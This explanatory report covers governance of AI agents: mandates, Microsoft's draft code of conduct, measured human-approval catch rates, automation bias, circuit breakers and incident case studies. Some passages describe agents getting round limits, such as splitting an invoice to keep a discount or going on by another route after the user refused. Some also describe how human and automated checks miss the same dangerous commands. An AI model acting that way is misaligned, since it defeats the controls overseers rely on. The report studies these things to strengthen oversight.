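IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and test the agent, and security teams set baseline safeguards and regularly attack the system to test it. It advises requiring approval for irreversible actions and for behaviour far outside the usual pattern, such as a delivery route twice the median length. It expects some risk to remain and asks the organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

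Its case studies show how companies have applied similar ideas. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels and reviews the higher levels more strictly. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place. By default, it also restricts agents that come with a vendor's product to working within that product. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, but the agents start only when a set workflow calls them, and they make no decisions. The companies describe their own arrangements and give little evidence on how many errors the limits prevented.

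### Failing a task to keep a rule

An agent that meets an obstacle can stop, ask, or look for another way to finish. Users often want it to look for another way, but doing so becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a limit on what the agent may do. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft for public consultation in September 2026, addresses this danger. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task.

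Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It covers the company's in-house models and bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). It absolutely prohibits some actions, such as cyberattacks, and more broadly bans models from evading human control by deception or by colluding with other systems.

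A supplier might offer a 2 per cent discount on a $12,000 invoice if the firm pays today, while the manager is on a flight. The payment agent could save $240 by asking the supplier to reissue the bill as two invoices of $6,000. Under Microsoft's rule, it should give up the discount and report why. The manager then has to treat that report as a success, because judging the agent, or the staff who run it, only by how many invoices they clear would reward the workaround.

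When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. Even after training, the code would be more like a well-taught habit than an enforced limit, so it would not replace the permissions and payment checks. It would help most where those have gaps, because an agent that isn't inclined to get round a rule is less likely to find them. The drawback is that an agent that keeps to a rule may fail its task, which can sometimes do serious harm, as with the cap on a hospital's medicine orders in an epidemic.

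### Permission in advance for emergencies

Organisations prepare for emergencies by deciding in advance what people or systems may do. Nurses and paramedics often work under standing orders, which let them give certain drugs in defined circumstances without calling a doctor. An AI agent can have a similar list of permitted actions, mostly ones that somebody can reverse. For example, a payment agent might hold all payments to one supplier, and a security agent might isolate a computer.

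Limiting the list to reversible actions is a good default, but delay can also do irreversible harm. Nobody can undo an injection of adrenaline, yet doctors authorise it in advance for severe allergic reactions because waiting may kill the patient and the usual dose rarely does lasting harm. An organisation that puts an irreversible action on its list should be able to argue, in the same way, that waiting could do serious harm and that the action itself rarely does.

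Some emergencies need permissions that are not on the list. Suppose the wholesaler's cold store fails at two in the morning, and the only available repair firm wants a $15,000 deposit. The firm is not on file, and the sum is over the limit. The duty manager could then give the agent emergency access to pay up to $20,000 to that one firm. IT staff call this "break-glass" access, after the glass in front of a fire alarm. The access expires automatically after two hours. If more time is needed, the duty manager has to decide again.

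The agent may tighten its own limits when it detects trouble, because a false alarm causes only some delay. It should not be able to loosen them by declaring an emergency, since anyone who can feed it false information could get it to declare one. Where no person can respond in time, the firm can make looser limits depend on a signal that the agent does not control. For example, a hospital's higher limit for buying medicine could take effect when the public health authority announces an epidemic.

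Someone other than the person who opened the emergency access must review every use, preferably by the next working day. The reviewer checks whether the emergency was real, whether the agent did anything unrelated to it, and whether the ordinary mandate should have covered the case. Missed reviews should be reported to the accountable owner's superior. Emergency access should stay available while a review is overdue, because someone else may need it.

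### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long allowed emergency access to patient records, with discouraging results. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined a hospital system that let staff override the normal restrictions if they gave a reason. Staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative. The ordinary permissions may have been too narrow for the work, so the staff were not necessarily doing anything wrong.

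The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more dangerous version in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for flight after flight until a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in January 1986. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People treat an exception that turned out well as a reason to allow the next one, even when the good result was partly luck.

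A firm can detect this by writing down, when it signs the mandate, how many exceptions it expects. Suppose the wholesaler expects five a month. If exceptions arise independently, a month with 12 or more would occur by chance only about once in 15 years, so 12 is a good reason to investigate. Each month should be compared with the original five rather than with the month before, because exceptions that grow by 10 per cent a month change little from one month to the next but reach nearly 16 after a year.

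Reviewers can also learn from the reasons people give for exceptions. Forty exceptions with the same short explanation suggest either that the mandate has a gap or that people are pasting in a stock reason, and a reviewer can usually tell which by reading five of them. Reviewers should also look into repeated extensions of temporary access and any supplier who always seems to need urgent payment. When the same kind of exception keeps coming up, the mandate's owner should either add it to the mandate, with its own limit, or refuse it from then on.

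An emergency route that nobody has used for a year may no longer work, because the duty manager may have left or the login may have expired. The firm can check with a drill, using the route to pay one dollar to a test account at two in the morning.

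## What human approval catches under time pressure

The wholesaler's mandate requires the finance manager's approval for unusual payments, which protects the firm only if she spots the bad ones. Her approval rate is a poor measure of how well she does this, since most of the requests she gets deserve approval. To find out what she catches, somebody has to slip in a request they already know is bad.

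### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested human approval in Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

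The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated classifier, which sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout.

That decline fits Ghanem's hypothesis that approvers catch fewer errors as their workload rises, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the point at which the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly through many prompts may account for some of the decline.

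The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and an engineer whose own firm's database was at risk might read more carefully. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its check blocked. The company was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making automated checking the default. But even if careful professionals caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

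In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's single prompts but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex, but the high approval rate could also reflect users correctly approving harmless commands. Users who reject a plan may have caught a danger, or they may simply want a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage with plans in a way they rarely do with single commands.

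Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

### Why prompts get so little attention

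People can do better than 13.6 per cent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach.

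The task was easier than the one Anthropic's testers faced because each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. The two rates also measure different things. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, and nearly nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport.

Yan also tested whether people who see fewer prompts look harder at each one. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them with about 11 prompts instead of 18. They then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked about every action. Yan added people to the second group later without random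 assignment, and its members saw a different mix of actions, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, cutting prompts by 40 per cent may not restore approvers' attention.

Effective approval also depends on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that handle files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of changes give the approver much more information.

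Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers check an agent's actions much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, which was not significantly different from the 67 per cent of other developers who did so. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of the rest), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than their peers for six of the seven types of action.

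One habit, inspecting diffs, which list exactly what has changed in a file, did go with more careful approval. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without careful checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. These are survey answers from volunteers, so they show what developers believe they do, and careful developers may just be more likely to do both.

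### Two checks that miss the same things

A firm might keep both the automated check and the human approver, expecting each to catch what the other misses. If their errors were independent, people would catch 13.6 per cent of the commands that got past the check, the same share as they caught of all the others. Anthropic's published counts make it possible to test for this independence.

| | Check blocked | Check missed | Total |
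|---|---|---|---|
| People blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| People approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands. People would have stopped about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of the check's, but they stopped six. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in 100.

Engineers call this correlated failure, and the payment agent and its checker had the same problem when both found the same invoices hard. Besides the formula used there, Ghanem gives a ratio, which works for two reviewers as well:

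ratio = share that both miss ÷ (share that people miss × share that the check misses)

A ratio of 1 means that the errors are independent. A ratio above 1 means that people and the check tend to miss the same commands, and a ratio below 1 means that they tend to miss different ones. Here the ratio is 110 ÷ 100, or about 1.10. That excess is larger than it looks, because people missed so many commands that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16 even if they had caught nothing that the check missed. The catch rates show the problem more clearly, since people stopped 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check stopped but only 5.2 per cent of those it let through.

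The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to everyone. Adding a second human approver may have the same problem. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task.

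Showing one reviewer the other's verdict can make their errors more correlated. If the finance manager's screen shows that a payment has passed all automated checks, she has a reason to check it less carefully. Anthropic's testers saw no such message, so an approver who sees one may well catch even less than they did.

### What one review is worth

Whether a review is worth having depends on more than its catch rate. Its value is

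chance of harm × size of harm × share caught − cost of review and delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5 per cent of an agent's actions would do harm, each harmful action costs $40,000, and each review costs $10 in reviewer time and delay. The expected harm is $200 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions prevents about $27 of that, for a net gain of about $17 per review. If the same reviewer has already answered 50 prompts and now catches 5 per cent, each review prevents $10 of harm, which only covers its cost.

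The automated check prevents about $178 of the $200 in harm, leaving $22. A person who then catches 5.2 per cent of the remaining harm prevents about $1, but the review costs $10. Even if the person's errors were independent of the automated check's, the review would prevent only $3.

| Arrangement | Expected harm before the review | Share caught | Harm prevented | Gain after the $10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
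| Person alone, $40,000 at stake | $200 | 13.6% | $27 | $17 |
| Person alone, after 50 prompts | $200 | 5% | $10 | $0 |
| Person after the check, $40,000 at stake | $22 | 5.2% | $1 | −$9 |
| Person after the check, $4 million at stake | $2,203 | 5.2% | $114 | $104 |

The result is reversed in the last row, where a harmful action would cost $4 million. Review is then worth ten times its cost, even if the reviewer catches only one in 20 of the remaining dangers. With the other figures unchanged, review after the check breaks even when the harm is about $350,000.

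Larger stakes also justify a slower review. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on the evidence, at a cost of $60, and catches 40 per cent of what the check misses. With $4 million at stake, the review prevents about $880 of expected harm, for a net gain of about $820, far more than from the quick review. With $40,000 at stake, it prevents only about $9 of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

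An assessment of human review should count the good actions that reviewers wrongly refuse, which can be numerous. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and made a final decision. The system's help raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the system's own. They failed to correct many of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. The participants were untrained and had no information that the system lacked. A finance manager who knows the supplier is better placed, but a firm that gives her the last word should check that her refusals are mostly right.

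### Automation bias and the clock

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts for it, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI estimates were accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

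Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias whenever an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of that threshold and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements (about 7 per cent). No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image. The AI also led experts to correct 29 earlier mistakes, and their estimates became more accurate on average.

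Automation bias occurred in 19 of the 280 judgements made with a countdown and 19 of the 280 made without one, so time pressure did not make it more frequent. The average error in those cases grew from 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it, but with so few cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. A countdown on each image is also a poor imitation of a pathologist's day, in which the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

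Relying more on an automated aid under time pressure can improve decisions. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier study by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it more, and matched or beat its accuracy. Similarly, Hua and colleagues' participants changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of pairs after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds, and the system's help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces most briefly. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under pressure, but it made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a good test.

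Other experiments found that time pressure made people rely on AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments whose results seem to conflict. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry stay close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

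That doesn't explain the face-matching result, where people judged first and still relied on the system more under pressure. The difference may depend on which step was rushed. Hua's participants had little time to look at the faces but unlimited time to revise, so their first judgement was shaky and they had good reason to defer to the system. Someone with a confident first judgement and no time to reconsider will probably keep it.

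A hurried approver is usually in the worst position, because she sees the agent's proposal first and has little time to examine the evidence or change her mind. She is also likely to miss things. In the experiment reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent. Missed targets, which correspond to dangerous actions that an approver lets through, rose more than false alarms did.

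A deadline can worsen decisions even when people have enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's advice as a second opinion. People took about 30 seconds per review without a deadline, but only about 20 when given a limit of 30. Under the limit, the group that also read an AI-written explanation accepted less of the good advice and rejected less of the bad. A countdown on a firm's approval screen may therefore rush decisions that the firm doesn't need any sooner.

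### Judging before seeing the advice

If people stay close to whatever came first, a firm can ask approvers to form their own view before they see the machine's. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested both orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In their second experiment, with 316 people, those under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, but they also followed wrong advice more. Mastrianni and colleagues report that accuracy was similar in either order. Showing the advice first therefore seems to suit many small decisions, but not those where following a single wrong answer could ruin the firm.

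In the first of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits after the experimenters removed it. Likewise, a manager who rushes through a backlog in the morning may not slow down for the one large payment that arrives after lunch.

Giving advice second need not take longer. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other medical staff on 12 simulated cases of injured patients, some of whom needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view from the facts as they came in. They made more correct decisions than without AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong, and took no longer. (The recommendation did not do significantly better than a plain summary of the patient's data, so the order of events may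 deserve only part of the credit.)

In Ghanem's framework, approvers must make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. This is easy to arrange for a disputed bill. The payment agent shows the manager the delivery records, and she writes down what the firm should pay before she sees the agent's figure. If the two differ by more than, say, $1,000, she looks again. This also avoids approval based only on the agent's own summary, which could be worse than no approval in the earlier model. The method works badly for a single software command, because the command is itself the recommendation and the approver has nothing to judge until it appears.

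### Raising the stakes

Reminding approvers how much depends on them may not help them catch an AI's mistakes. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. One group believed that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus, while the other believed that it was mild and that £1.50 was at risk. The high-stakes group took longer over each case with AI support but were no more accurate, and they followed the AI's wrong advice more often.

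When the AI disagreed with a correct answer that people had reached alone, the typical member of the low-stakes group kept that answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in the high-stakes group. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the two groups rated the task as equally important, so Johnson may not have raised the stakes very far. Johnson suggests that people who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure, partly to share responsibility. Haduong and Smith's results also give little support for penalties, since the threat of losing 80 cents for each wrong answer had mixed effects. Extra effort helps only if approvers have something to check the AI's advice against.

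### Where approval should sit

Approval is most useful on plans and on rare, serious actions, where the approver has time to judge. A plan lets one person review many actions together while it is still easy to change course, and it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. If a supplier disputes 40 bills after a price change, a manager who spends half an hour reviewing how the agent proposes to settle them will probably do more good than one who approves 40 payments one at a time.

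An approved plan protects the firm only if the agent keeps to it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they asked. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. The software should therefore turn the approved plan into temporary limits, such as the 40 bills and a maximum total, and send the agent back to the manager if it needs to exceed them. A refusal should cover the intended result as well as the particular step.

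The formula favours approval for single actions where the possible loss is very large, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A manager who reads "$180,000 to an account added yesterday; the bank cannot recall it" has much more information for the decision than one who reads a payment code.

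Small, frequent actions are better controlled by enforced limits, automated checks and sample audits, with a person able to interrupt. Removing human approval for these actions loses little protection if approvers were catching one in 20 bad actions, but a firm without a working automated check should be slower to remove it. In the example above, a fresh approver was still worth $17 an action.

The firm can measure its own catch rate instead of relying on Anthropic's. Ghanem recommends planting known faults among the real requests. The wholesaler could put one false invoice a week in front of the manager and have software block the payment whatever she decides. If she catches 7 of 50 in a year, her true rate probably lies between 7 and 26 per cent, which is precise enough to show that her approval is weak protection. The firm should then give her fewer cases, better evidence and more time,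 and test again. If she still misses most of the false invoices, it should set the agent's limits as though nobody were checking.

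## Supervising and stopping fast action

When approvers miss most bad actions, the loss depends on how quickly somebody notices and stops the agent. A simple formula gives the amount at risk in the meantime:

possible loss = rate of action × value of each action × time to detect, decide and stop

Suppose the wholesaler upgrades to a faster payment agent that makes 200 payments of $1,500 an hour. A fault makes every payment wrong, and half an hour passes before anyone stops the agent. By then the firm has sent out 200 × $1,500 × 0.5, or $150,000. A limit of 50 payments an hour would have cut this to $37,500.

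| Arrangement | Payments an hour | Time to stop | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 30 minutes | $150,000 |
| An alert that shortens detection | 200 | 10 minutes | $50,000 |
| A rate limit | 50 | 30 minutes | $37,500 |
| The alert and the rate limit | 50 | 10 minutes | $12,500 |
| An automatic halt after ten suspect payments | Any | Automatic | $15,000 |

The automatic halt is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. It limits the loss to ten payments however fast the agent works, but only if software can tell which payments are suspect. A rate limit works without identifying suspect payments. It would increase the time to process a day's 300 invoices from an hour and a half to six hours, which hardly matters for bills due that day.

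Circuit breakers also stop good work. If invoices arrive at random over an eight-hour day, the agent makes 37.5 payments in an average hour. A breaker that trips above 50 payments in an hour would halt ordinary business about 40 times a year, and staff would soon restart the agent without checking why it stopped. A limit of 60 would trip by chance about once in two years and let through at most ten more bad payments, worth $15,000. Neither limit would catch an agent that pays the wrong accounts at its normal speed.

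### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, costing it more than $460 million. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

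The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and determined when Power Peg should stop, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the software switch that had turned Power Peg on.

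Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed the last of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

From about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The group had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

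After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy back.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. The unwanted positions eventually totalled $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit. Knight's monitoring screen also did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

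Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Rolling back to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works, and Knight was experimenting on a system still connected to the market.

| What happened | Control that Knight lacked | Equivalent for the payment agent |
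|---|---|---|
| A technician missed a server | A second person checks every installation | A colleague compares the live settings with the signed mandate |
| Staff ignored 97 emails | Error messages feed into monitoring | Alerts ring the duty manager's phone |
| The router kept trading on completed orders | Software compares orders going out with orders coming in | Software compares payments with unpaid invoices |
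| The position passed every sensible size | A firm-wide limit blocks further orders | The bank enforces a daily total |
| Staff looked for the cause while trading continued | A rule says when to disconnect | Staff suspend the agent's login, then investigate |

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not examine more broadly whether its systems could block erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this response and concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the August losses.

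Disconnecting the agent first is also risky. If the wholesaler stops its agent after a payment has left the bank but before the accounts record it, the agent may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. The firm should therefore rehearse stopping and restarting the agent, and reconcile the accounts with the bank before the agent resumes. Any member of staff who sees something wrong should be able to stop the agent, but only someone who understands why it stopped should be able to restart it.

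### Limits on trades and halts across the market

US law already required some of what Knight lacked. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

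Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. Its reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million, far less than its trading loss, to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

A broker's own limits can't stop a fall caused by many firms selling at once. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9 per cent from the previous close and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide circuit breakers of the time did not halt trading, because the Dow Jones index had to fall 10 per cent to trigger them.

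A much smaller halt did help. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Individual shares had no comparable pause, and some kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before.

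Regulators then tightened the rules. Since 2013, the whole market has halted for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except late in the afternoon. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. Separate rules keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

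A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to calm. Traders who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, and their sales push prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, looked for the effect in trading records from Taiwan, where a share's price could not move more than a set percentage in a day. Prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit, which matters more in a crash, was weak.

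In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the rules' fourth trading day, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rules that day. Prices were already falling, so it is impossible to tell how much the rules added to the decline. But because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, traders had a strong reason to sell after the first halt, before the second threshold was reached.

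The US rules have wider gaps and seem to have worked better. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020. The index closed below its level at the halt on three of them, but its fall never reached 13 per cent. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, though the group included the exchanges that operate them. Halts in individual securities caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when there were 1,278 of them in 471 shares and funds. Traders found it hard to price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

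Brief halts seem useful when automated trading has moved faster than potential buyers can respond, and less useful when everyone is selling for a good reason. The magnet effect also depends on people anticipating the halt, so staff might cause it but a software fault would not. If the wholesaler's managers know that the agent stops at $900,000 a day, some will submit their invoices early on busy days, and the agent will reach the limit sooner.

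### Releasing changes in stages

A software update is also a fast action, since one command can change millions of computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC and crashed more than eight million devices, an average of over 100,000 a minute.

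CrowdStrike had released the update relying on tests it had run in March. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to download the correction, so somebody had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days later. The exposure formula covers only the time until the harm stops spreading. An organisation also needs to know how long repairs will take, and ideally to have a way to make them that does not depend on the broken system.

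In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. An update would go first to a small group of computers, known as a canary release, and then to larger groups while CrowdStrike monitored how the computers performed. If it had started with 1 per cent, about 80,000 devices would have crashed instead of eight million. Since the fault crashed computers almost at once, even a 15-minute trial would probably have revealed it.

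The same method suits a change to an AI agent. The wholesaler could let a new model handle 5 per cent of invoices for a week, with the old one ready to take over. The wholesaler should choose those invoices at random, because success on simple bills from familiar suppliers would be weak evidence of how the model handles disputed ones.

### The outages of November 2026

Staged release can't catch a fault that takes months to appear. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and other office services failed around the world. The company traced the failure to a software change it had begun releasing in July. The change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic.

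Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect surfaced when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams service had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway were out of action. An automatic response that works well when a few servers fail can overload the rest when many fail together, so it needs its own limit.

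Other failures followed within days. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a network malfunction that stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, payment delays at JPMorgan Chase, and disruption to Apple's services after an internal update. On 17 November, a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went down. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage.

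Officials connected the NSA outage to security patches. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, including at the NSA. In its own statement, quoted in ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), the agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

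The claim that the patches were *rushed* has weaker support. It comes from a newspaper report, relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, which relied on three unnamed people who described private talks between Congress, bank executives and the NSA. In public, Clayton told a House committee that the rate of patching was increasing. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations felt enormous pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once". Neither said that the NSA had skipped a test or a stage.

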